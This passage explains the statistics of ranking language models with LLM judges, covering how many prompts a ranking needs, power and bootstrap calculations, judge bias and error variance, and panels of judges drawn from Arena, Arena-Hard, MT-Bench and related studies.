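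Disagreements between LLM judges and voters are hard to interpret. In an analysis that Arena published in September 2026, summarised by Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 battles from that year. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a taste that differs from the public's, or many of the votes may be careless or idiosyncratic.

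Han and Kim had the same difficulty. Their three cheaper judges, from three different companies, all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the battles where each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if they had disagreed with the voter independently. However, when all the votes for each pair of models were averaged, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. This suggests much of the disagreement on single battles came from noise in the votes. Having several people vote on the same battles would settle whether it did.

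The 3,000 Arena votes in the MT-Bench study came from 2,114 internet addresses, or about 1.4 votes per address. Voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they know better than any outside rater what they wanted, but they may not be able to check a proof or a piece of code. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards like Arena's measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, not how well models do in long, consequential tasks. That is a fair description of the overall ranking, though Arena's separate rankings for hard and expert prompts partly address the problem.

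*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises how Arena treats the companies it ranks. It reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimates that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena also removed open models from the site more often, which made the rankings less reliable. Arena objected that the training gain the paper reported was on Arena-Hard, not on Arena itself, but this doesn't answer these complaints.

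Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of five points, the highest rating will be about ten points too high on average. This advantage disappears if the published rating uses only votes cast after the release. Private testing would still help a company find the version that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the most useful one elsewhere.

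Any distortion in Arena's ranking also affects tests that score LLM judges by their agreement with it. If a company has tuned a model to Arena's voters, an accurate judge may rank that model lower than Arena does and score worse for it. A judge that shares the voters' bias towards confident, well-formatted answers would score better. For maths and code, designers can avoid this problem by testing the judge on pairs with a known correct answer. Creative writing and advice have no such answer, but several independent votes on each pair would be a better standard than one.

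## How many prompts a ranking needs

The number of prompts a ranking needs depends mainly on how close the models are. The simplest case has two models, one judge that compares them directly on every prompt, and no ties. Every prompt is then a win or a loss for model A. The standard error measures the typical chance variation in A's win rate:

standard error = √(w(1 − w) / n)

Here w is A's win rate and n is the number of prompts. At a win rate of 50% on 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±4.4 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

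### Planning for a given lead

On 500 prompts, an observed win rate above 54.4% is enough to conclude that A is better. But if A's true win rate is exactly 54.4%, the observed rate falls below that about half the time, and the test fails to detect a real difference. A plan therefore needs a target for power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. The usual choice is 80% power at the 5% significance level, at which two equal models appear different in 5% of tests.

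For 80% power, A's true win rate has to be far enough above 50% to clear the 1.96 standard errors of the test, plus another 0.84 standard errors so that 80% of results land beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − ½)²

| True win rate | Lead on the Elo scale | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 108 | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 259 |
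| 55% | 35 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 | about 6,560 |
| 51% | 7 | about 19,600 | about 26,300 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that its test of self-preference would need about 114 observations for 90% power at a win rate of 65%, one more than in the table.

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to confirm it, so small leads soon become impractical to detect. Confirming the two-point lead at the top of Arena in September 2026 would take roughly 237,000 prompts in a direct comparison.

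Ties increase the number of prompts needed because they don't favour either model. If a quarter of the prompts end in a tie and A wins 60% of the rest, the designers still need 194 prompts with a winner, or about 259 in total.

### Comparing two models through a baseline

In a baseline design, the gap between A and B is the difference between two win rates, so it contains the sampling error of both. Near 50%, each model's result on a single prompt has a variance of 0.25. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, the difference has this variance:

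0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × ρ × 0.25 = 0.5 × (1 − ρ)

The number of prompts for 80% power is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × (1 − ρ) / gap²

For a gap of five points, this is about 1,570 × (1 − ρ). If the results are uncorrelated, the designers need about 1,570 prompts, twice as many as for a direct comparison at 55%. The formula is a special case of one in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) that applies to any benchmark that scores two models on the same questions.

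Two models' results usually correlate, because some prompts are hard for both and on others the baseline's answer is so poor that both beat it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. As the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the number of prompts needed to detect a five-point gap falls from about 1,100 to 470. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, that implies a correlation of about 0.5, which would require 785 prompts. These correlations come mostly from tests with an answer key, so the designers of a judged benchmark should calculate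 the correlation from their own results.

The saving requires analysing the difference prompt by prompt. A reader who has only two published win rates and their intervals can't use the correlation. If ρ is 0.5 and the intervals are equally wide, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the win rates is twice as large as a prompt-by-prompt test would need.

The choice of baseline also affects how many prompts are needed. Suppose model A would beat model B on 55% of prompts. With a baseline exactly as strong as B, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts win rates of 55% for A and 50% for B, a gap of five points. With a much weaker baseline that B beats 90% of the time, A's predicted win rate is 91.7%, so the gap is only 1.7 points. Detecting it takes about 4,700 prompts if the results are uncorrelated. The variance is smaller near 90%, but not by enough to make up for the smaller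 gap.

### Several answers to each prompt

Part of the sampling error comes from the models rather than the prompts, because a chatbot may answer the same prompt well on one attempt and poorly on the next. Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt reduces this error. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

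Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation between answers is usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points if the analysis doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers it to 8 points, and also averaging each model's scores over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

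With an LLM judge, though, every new answer needs new verdicts, so ten answers per prompt need ten times as many verdicts as one. Averaging over several answers per prompt is therefore most useful when good prompts are scarce. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the error from sampling these particular prompts would remain.

Miller advises against setting the models' temperature to zero to get stable answers with less computation. Doing so changes the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure, and it can turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which averaging over repeated attempts can't reduce. In a true-or-false example, it triples the variance between questions.

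### The closest neighbours

A full ranking can be no more certain than the order of its closest pairs. For example, a judge might directly compare 20 models on 500 prompts, where each model is 20 Elo points stronger than the next.

| Places apart | Win rate of the better model | Chance of detecting the difference with 500 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 25% | about 2,370 |
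| 2 | 55.7% | 73% | about 595 |
| 3 | 58.5% | 97% | about 270 |
| 5 | 64.0% | nearly 100% | 98 |

Of the 190 pairs, 153 are at least three places apart, and 500 prompts will separate nearly all of them. The benchmark can therefore have high separability even if it can't tell most neighbouring models apart. Real models are also unevenly spaced, and if two of the 20 are only five Elo points apart, separating them takes about 38,000 prompts.

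Much larger tests have the same problem. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the number of questions available with the number needed to tell two models apart with 80% power. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has about 12,000 questions, but that was too few for four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. The number of such pairs rose to six after allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject.

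Testing many pairs requires even more prompts. If all 20 models were equally good, 190 tests at the 5% level would produce 9.5 false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%. For 190 tests, it raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.65. A pair with a 60% win rate then needs about 500 prompts instead of 194, and a pair at 55% needs about 2,000 instead of 783.

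This correction is stricter than necessary because tests on the same prompts tend to be wrong together. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends methods that account for this. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, which applies to any benchmark as small as MT-Bench.

### The best model, tiers or a complete order

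Ranking two models correctly takes fewer prompts than showing that the difference between them is statistically significant. If model A's true win rate against model B is 52%, A comes out ahead on 500 prompts about 81% of the time, but the difference is significant only about 14% of the time. A developer who has to choose one of the two should take the one with more wins, even if the difference isn't significant. If the choice is wrong, the loss is small, because the models are nearly equal.

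The same reasoning applies to finding the best of 20 models. The number of prompts needed depends on the best model's lead over its closest rivals, not on the gaps in the middle of the ranking. But first place can be unstable even when the ranking as a whole looks reliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked different wordings of an instruction, instead of models, by how well a model did with each. With 50 maths questions, repeated rankings agreed on the best wording only about 40% of the time. Agreement on first place stayed low in most settings, even where the rankings correlated fairly well.

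Luck also inflates the winner's score, as it does when a company tests many private versions on Arena. If 20 models each had a true win rate of 50% and independent results on 500 prompts, the highest measured win rate would average about 54.2%. The designers should therefore confirm the winner on fresh prompts.

Sorting models into tiers is a more modest goal than ranking them individually, and it avoids false precision. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resamples a leaderboard's tasks, ranks the models each time and records how often each model takes each place. This gives each model a range of plausible ranks, and models whose ranges all share at least one rank form a tier. For example, models with ranges of 1–3, 1–4 and 2–5 are in the same tier because all three ranges include ranks 2 and 3. A model with a range of 5–7 starts the next tier.

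Bradley-Terry ratings can also provide such ranges. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method that counts the models whose intervals are entirely above or entirely below a given model's interval. If three of 20 models are clearly better and 12 are clearly worse, the model's rank is between 4 and 8. The other models' intervals have to be slightly wider than usual for the range to have its stated confidence.

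More prompts make the tiers smaller. Two models in the same tier are not necessarily equally good, because the benchmark may have too few prompts to separate them.

A complete ranking is the most demanding goal and often not worth pursuing. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand estimated that, with one judge, a benchmark using pointwise scores would reverse two neighbours in the true top ten 45% to 49% of the time, close to a coin flip. The neighbours' average scores differed by about 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

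### Why 95,000 results are still 500 prompts

A round-robin of 20 models on 500 prompts produces 190 × 500 = 95,000 pair results, and each model takes part in 9,500. If those 9,500 were independent, a win rate of 50% would have an interval of ±1.0 point. But they aren't independent, because a model's single answer to each prompt is compared with the answers of all 19 opponents, and a bad answer loses most of those comparisons.

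This effect is easy to calculate for 20 equally good models and a judge that makes no errors. On each prompt, a model's answer is equally likely to finish in any place from first to last, so the share of opponents it beats is spread evenly between 0 and 1. That share has a variance of 0.092, whereas the average of 19 independent results would have a variance of 0.25 / 19, or 0.013. The true variance is seven times as large, which widens the interval from ±1.0 points to ±2.7. For m models, the variance is (m + 1)/3 times as large.

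Nineteen comparisons on one prompt are therefore worth about as much as 2.7 comparisons on separate prompts. This helps explain a finding by Gao and colleagues, who fixed the total number of verdicts and varied how many went to each prompt. On average, the ranking matched Arena's less closely when they used fewer prompts with more comparisons on each.

A confidence interval has to reflect this dependence. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) describes a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. For a judged benchmark with 500 prompts, it works like this:

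1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, include all its verdicts, for every pair of models and both orders.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry ratings again and record each model's rating and rank.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and use the middle 95% of each model's ratings as its interval.

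To compare two models, the designers should calculate the difference between the models' ratings in each repetition and measure the spread of those differences. This takes advantage of the correlation between the models' results.

In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), four models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 sets of scientific papers, which gave six pairs of proposals per set and 1,200 in total. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single pairs. The formula above gives 29% for four models and a perfect judge, and a judge's random errors should lower that figure. The order of the four models was the same in all 10,000 repetitions. The choice of method matters more with 20 models, because the correct intervals could be up to 2.6 times as wide as those from resampling single pairs.

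Prompts can also depend on one another. MT-Bench has two turns per conversation, and Arena-Hard has two prompts per topic. If results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the variance rises by 20%, and Arena-Hard's 500 prompts are equivalent to about 417 independent ones. Resampling whole conversations or topics accounts for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples paraphrases of the same question together, and cites research that found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. In Miller's data, allowing for related questions made the standard error 10% larger on one reading test and three times as large on another.

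### What random judge errors cost

The calculations so far use the win rate in the judge's verdicts. If the judge picks the wrong answer at random on a share e of prompts, a model's lead shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size, as the formula for random errors showed. The number of prompts depends on the square of the lead, so it grows by this factor:

1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Share of wrong verdicts | Factor | Prompts if the better model truly wins 55% |
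|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 783 |
| 15% | 2.04 | about 1,600 |
| 25% | 4 | about 3,140 |
| 35% | 11.1 | about 8,700 |

A judge with cheaper verdicts can therefore cost more overall. One that is wrong 35% of the time needs 5.4 times as many prompts as one that is wrong 15% of the time, so it saves money on judging only if each verdict costs less than about a fifth as much. The designers also have to find the extra prompts and pay for the models' answers to them.

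The judge's rate of disagreement with human voters is only a rough estimate of its error rate, since the votes are noisy too. If the error rate is measured on easy pairs, the estimated number of prompts needed to rank close models will also be too low.

### How the calculations compare with real benchmarks

The table gives the minimum detectable difference at 80% power for prompt sets the size of MT-Bench (80 prompts), Arena-Hard (500) and AlpacaEval (805). It accounts only for sampling error and treats the prompts as independent.

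| Prompts | Lowest detectable win rate in a direct comparison | Smallest detectable gap through a baseline, uncorrelated results | The same with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65.4% | 22.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 500 | 56.2% | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 805 | 54.9% | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, detecting the median gap of 1.1 points between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten would take about 16,000 prompts.

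Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a three-point difference. That example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which vary less than wins and losses. Detecting a three-point gap between win rates near 50% against a baseline requires about 2,180 prompts, assuming a correlation of 0.5 as in Miller's example.

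Rankings from small random subsets of prompts can correlate closely with Arena's without contradicting these numbers. The correlation is high as soon as models far apart in strength are in the right order, which takes few prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the baseline rankings by Son and colleagues already correlated closely with Arena's at 50 prompts and hardly improved between 250 and 500. The remaining errors are mostly between models close in strength, where 250 extra prompts make little difference, or come from real disagreement between the judge and Arena's voters. The larger subsets also share many of their prompts, so their results are bound to be similar.

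Han and Kim needed even fewer comparisons for the 23 pairs in which human voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time. To reproduce that preference in 95% of samples, 25 votes were enough for 15 pairs, 50 for another seven and 100 for the last one. The formula gives 194 votes for a 60% win rate because it requires a statistically significant result, whereas Han and Kim only required the preferred model to be ahead. With that weaker requirement, the formula gives about 65 votes at 60% and 27 at 65%, which fits their results. The 23 pairs also exclude the most closely matched models, which would have needed many more votes.

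Arena-Hard's published intervals fit the calculations less well. On its first leaderboard, Claude 3 Sonnet's interval was about ±2.2 points, half the ±4.4 expected from 500 wins and losses. Ties narrow an interval, but they would explain the difference only if about three quarters of the prompts ended in ties. The bootstrap is a more likely reason. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes resampling the judgments, and each prompt has two, one for each order of the answers. If the program draws these two separately and treats a strong preference as three separate wins, it counts the same prompt several times. The intervals would then be too narrow, and Arena-Hard's reported separability too high.

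Anand measured the minimum detectable difference on about 20 prompts, with four judges comparing systems to a fixed baseline in both orders, and extrapolated to other numbers of prompts. The figures are the smallest differences that would be statistically significant, without the extra margin needed for 80% power. With one judge, *Ask Which, Not How Good* puts this threshold at 19.1 points for 30 prompts, 10.1 for 500 and 9.8 for 805. Of 53 win-rate improvements that Anand collected from published papers, 37 were below the threshold for these benchmark sizes, and the median improvement was 7.0 points.

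The threshold stays near ten points even with 500 prompts because Anand's estimate includes both sampling error and the judge's bias towards particular systems. That bias is the same on every prompt, so adding prompts doesn't reduce it. If sampling error were the only problem, going from 30 prompts to 500 would have lowered the threshold from 19.1 points to 4.7, and most of the 53 improvements might have passed.

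## Errors that more prompts cannot remove

Adding prompts doesn't reduce a judge's bias towards particular models, which is why the detection threshold in *Ask Which, Not How Good* stays near ten points. A single judge's results don't show this bias. Anand measures the bias by separating it from the other errors in a benchmark, and estimates how many judges are needed to reduce it.

### Splitting the error into its sources

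Anand uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. The sources in an exam are the pupils, questions and examiners, which correspond to the models, prompts and judges in a judged benchmark.

Some of this variation doesn't affect a ranking. A hard prompt lowers every model's score, and a strict judge marks every model down, so both effects cancel out as long as all models face the same prompts and the same judges. Four kinds of error don't cancel:

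- V_mp is the variance from models doing better on some prompts than on others.
- V_mj is the variance from judges rating particular models higher or lower than other judges do, on average over all prompts.
- V_mpj is the variance from a judge misjudging a particular model on a particular prompt.
- V_run is the variance between repeated runs of the same judge on the same input.

With n prompts, J judges and R runs, the error variance of a model's average score is:

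error variance = V_mp / n + V_mj / J + V_mpj / (n × J) + V_run / (n × J × R)

More prompts shrink every term except V_mj / J, which only more judges can reduce. The smallest difference between two models that is significant at the 5% level is:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because both models' averages contain error. With one judge and unlimited prompts, it reduces to 1.96 × √(2 × V_mj).

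Running the same judge again doesn't reduce V_mj either, because the second run has the same preferences. Anand included one judge twice, through two providers, and the two copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did. Self-preference explained at most 4.8% of V_mj, so keeping a judge from scoring its own answers would leave most of this error in place.

### The limit for pointwise scoring

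In the main study, nine judges scored answers from 42 model configurations (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand reports the results as reliability:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + error variance)

V_model is the variance of the configurations' underlying average scores. A reliability close to 1 means that new prompts and new judges would give nearly the same relative scores. A common minimum is 0.8. With a single judge, adding prompts cannot raise reliability above V_model / (V_model + V_mj).

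| Prompt set | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 on 30 prompts, all nine | The same, six current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Sieve | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The nine-judge figures are too pessimistic for most purposes. Anand added three of the nine judges to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and the duplicate from another provider. When the analysis includes only the six current judges, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four prompt sets. On the fourth, MT-Bench, the limit is 0.002 below 0.8, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether one current judge is enough.

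However, these limits apply to configurations, while a leaderboard ranks models. When Anand treated the three configurations of each model as one model, the nine-judge limit for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

The instruction matters about as much as the choice of judges. Anand first used one general rubric for every prompt set, then rescored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instruction, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. On the configurations, prompts and eight judges shared by both versions, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 on 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3.

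When the total number of scores is fixed, the best plan uses several judges from the start. For 120 scores per configuration on MT-Bench, Anand estimates that 30 prompts and four judges work better than 120 prompts and one judge. For 1,080 scores, the estimated best plan is 108 prompts and ten judges. Scoring the same answer twice with the same judge was never worth the extra scores.

### The pairwise test

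Judges agree far more when they compare two answers. Anand had four judges compare answers from 12 models with GPT-4o mini's answers to the same 24 prompts. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, which gave 4,608 verdicts. The reliability limit for a single judge rose to 0.986, and Anand concludes that one judge is enough.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and their win rates from 10% to 87%. The published variances correspond to a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between models and 3.3 points for a judge's bias towards a particular model. An error of 3.3 points hardly matters when one model wins 20% of its comparisons and another wins 80%, but it matters a great deal when they win 50% and 55%.

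The minimum detectable difference doesn't depend on how far apart the models are. Anand puts it at 10.1 points for 500 prompts and 9.8 for 805. With the published V_mj of 0.0011, the value for unlimited prompts is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092, or 9.2 points

So going from 500 prompts to infinitely many would lower the threshold by less than one point. Given the paper's variance, no number of prompts would let a single judge confirm a gain of seven points, the median gain. This conflicts with the paper's explanation for why 37 of 53 published win-rate gains fall below the threshold. Anand writes that this is "not because the ceiling binds" but because seven points is a small effect to measure on a few hundred prompts.

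Using more judges would reduce the smallest detectable gap between chatbots, if the judges' biases are independent. With unlimited prompts, two judges would lower this threshold to 6.5 points and four would lower it to 4.6. Detecting the median gap of 1.1 points between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten would take about 70 such judges.

The figure of 9.2 points is uncertain because only 19 or 20 of the 24 prompts had complete data, and the estimate of how much judges differ comes from four judges. Anand also fitted the model to each order separately, and again without the chatbots from 2023. The last column of the table shows the formula above applied to each published variance.

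| Data used | Models | V_mj | Reliability limit | Threshold with unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders | 11 | 0.00110 | 0.986 | 9.2 points |
| Tested model first | 11 | 0.00034 | 0.996 | 5.1 points |
| Baseline first | 12 | 0.00075 | 0.989 | 7.6 points |
| Tested model first, no 2023 models | 9 | 0.00207 | 0.954 | 12.6 points |
| Baseline first, no 2023 models | 9 | 0.00119 | 0.974 | 9.6 points |

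The estimate for both orders should not be the largest of the first three, because averaging two sets of results can't produce a variance greater than the larger of their two variances, provided the models and prompts are the same. Here the models and prompts differ slightly, and the estimates are noisy because there are so few judges. These fits are compatible with a threshold anywhere from about 5 to 13 points. Even 5 points is well above the gaps at the top of most leaderboards.

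The test also showed a large position bias. On average, a model's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This advantage varied between models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. If every model's answer comes first, comparing two models by their win rates against the baseline cancels the average advantage but not the differences between models.

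### Published gains

To compare these thresholds with reported improvements, Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 and had a language model extract the main result of each. Of 227 papers with a judged comparison, 157 had a usable figure. Sixty of these figures were pointwise gains that Anand could convert to a scale from 0 to 5, 53 were the win-rate gains, and 44 used scales with no clear conversion.

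The median pointwise gain was 0.28 points. Only MT-Bench appeared often enough to compare its results with its own threshold. The 17 gains on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 points, and all were below the threshold of 0.54 points for one judge and 80 prompts.

A gain below the threshold can still be real. The threshold may also be too strict for many of these papers, which often compare a model with an improved version of itself. If a judge's scores favor the first version's style, they will probably favor the second's too, so part of the bias should cancel. Anand's thresholds don't account for this because they treat every configuration's bias as independent. They also come from the general rubric, and MT-Bench's own instruction gave a slightly lower threshold on the same prompts.

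Readers usually can't check these papers for such errors. Fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty, and about a fifth stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation. Only 16% controlled for the order of the answers, although order doesn't matter for the papers that used pointwise scoring.

### Why Arena-Hard looks more precise

Arena-Hard separates 87.4% of model pairs with 500 prompts, and the confidence intervals on its first leaderboard extended only about two points either side of each score. Such precision seems impossible if differences under ten points are undetectable.

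The two figures measure different kinds of uncertainty. Arena-Hard's bootstrap intervals reflect how much the scores would change with different prompts but the same judge, so they don't include V_mj. Removing V_mj from Anand's pairwise estimate for 500 prompts lowers the threshold from 10.1 points to about 4. The rest of the difference in precision between the two benchmarks has other causes, including the way Arena-Hard's bootstrap may count one prompt several times.

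*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* also tests Arena-Hard with other judges, and each one produced a confident ranking. Separability ranged from 81.6% with Llama 3 70B to 87.4% with GPT-4 Turbo. But the rankings differed, and their Spearman correlation with Arena's human ranking was 70.5% with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found the same pattern with newer judges. Four judges each compared ten models against GPT-4-0314 on Arena-Hard's prompts, in ten runs at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top three and top five on every run. But of the 45 model pairs, it ordered 8 differently from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 differently from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only about three differently from Claude Haiku 4.5.

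Some of this disagreement may come from the set-up. A length limit cut off some longer answers, and judges may differ in how harshly they treat an unfinished answer. The baseline's answer always came first, so differences in the judges' position bias could also affect the rankings. Sampling error matters too, since Ayyagari estimates that the choice of prompts alone would leave five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking unresolved, even with a judge that never changed its verdict.

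In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models scored one another's MT-Bench answers and their own. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers clearly higher than those of Gemini 3 Flash (8.67 ± 0.12 against 8.20 ± 0.12). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash put Gemini 3 Flash first, and Llama 3.3 70B put Claude first. Qwen 2.5 7B rated itself joint first, but the other four judges put it last.

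A narrow interval from one judge is good evidence only of which model that judge prefers. A developer who wants to know which model is better also needs to know how much the result depends on the judge.

### Averaging several judges

The simplest remedy is to average the scores or verdicts of a panel of judges. In the variance model, averaging over J judges divides V_mj by J. Anand checked this with panels of two and three judges, and the remaining disagreement was close to the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.01.

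A panel of judges can compare the models with the same number of verdicts as a single judge. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges across prompts. With 500 prompts and five judges, each judge handles 100 prompts and judges every model on them, so every model gets the same mix of judges.

In their MT-Bench test, the researchers treated the average of a panel of five judges as the correct ranking and drew repeated samples with five scores per question. When one judge did all the scoring, the top-ranked model differed from the panel's choice 51% of the time. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20%. Having all five judges score the same answer gave 27%, because the scores then covered fewer different answers from each model. The comparison favours methods that use the whole panel, since the panel is also the standard, and it doesn't show that the panel's first choice was the best model.

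The choice of judges on a panel also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues compared panels with a balanced one that had a judge from each of four model families. When one judge on the panel came from the same family as one of the two models being compared, 18.5% of single-prompt outcomes changed. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of these outcomes.

### When judges make the same mistakes

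Averaging across judges removes the errors on which they differ but not the errors they all share, and analyzing their disagreements can't detect a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers, they all score a verbose model too high, and Anand's model includes this error in V_model, the term for real differences between models. The successful check on panels therefore tests only how the judges differ from one another.

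Detecting errors that judges share requires an outside standard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used items that 100 people had each answered. Most of the tasks were about logical relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from another. Nine judges from seven companies answered 1,000 items from each of three collections, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the human majority.

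To measure how much information the panel contained, Kohli calculated its effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. On the first collection φ was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Five judges gave 2.0, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would give only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

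All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, they would almost never all be wrong together. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from two companies. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items in the first collection, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On the other two collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the best judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%. The nine judges again amounted to about two votes.

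Without human labels, though, the designers don't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the first collection, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Han and Kim's rankings of nine chatbots show the same pattern. The majority vote of their five judges put 4 of 36 model pairs in a different order from human voters, compared with 2 for the best two judges and 15 for the worst. A panel therefore mainly protects against choosing a bad judge, though it can occasionally beat its best member. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together reached a Spearman correlation of 96.5% with Arena, slightly higher than either alone.

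Kohli's figure of two votes doesn't apply directly to a chatbot ranking. Judges often make errors together because an item is difficult or ambiguous. On a benchmark, these shared errors may favour model A on one prompt and model B on the next, in which case more prompts would average them out. Shared errors distort a ranking only if they keep favouring the same model, and Kohli's data don't show how common such errors are.

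Drawing several verdicts from one judge helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that the extra verdicts add little when their errors are correlated.

Designers without human labels often check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. This can expose a bad judge, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove that the result is right. Han and Kim tested this check on the 23 model pairs for which the human votes had a statistically clear winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with each other on all 23 pairs, including one on which both contradicted the voters, so the second judge added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the voters on only 7 of them. Requiring a second judge to confirm Luna's conclusions removed most of the mistakes, with 7 of the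 8 confirmed conclusions correct, but left 15 of the 23 pairs with no conclusion.

### Giving better judges more weight

An ordinary average counts a poor judge as much as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a weight for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = logistic(γ_k × (β_A − β_B))

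The β values are the models' strengths, as before, and γ_k is how sharply judge k separates strong models from weak ones. If A is 0.4 stronger than B, a judge with γ = 3 prefers A 77% of the time, one with γ = 1 prefers it 60% of the time, and one with γ = 0.05 prefers it barely more than 50% of the time. The program estimates the β and γ values together from the verdicts, without human labels, so a judge whose verdicts look random has little influence on the ranking.

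Ignoring these differences in judges' sharpness can make the intervals misleading. In simulations, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model was fitted to verdicts from judges of varying sharpness. As the number of comparisons grew, its 95% intervals contained the true strengths less often, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The weighted model's intervals contained the true strengths close to 95% of the time, as expected, because the simulated verdicts came from that model.

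On early Arena data with ten LLM judges, weighting raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the researchers describe as a correction. However, GPT-4 led Claude v1 by only 0.003, and both models' intervals were more than 0.4 wide, so the two were effectively tied.

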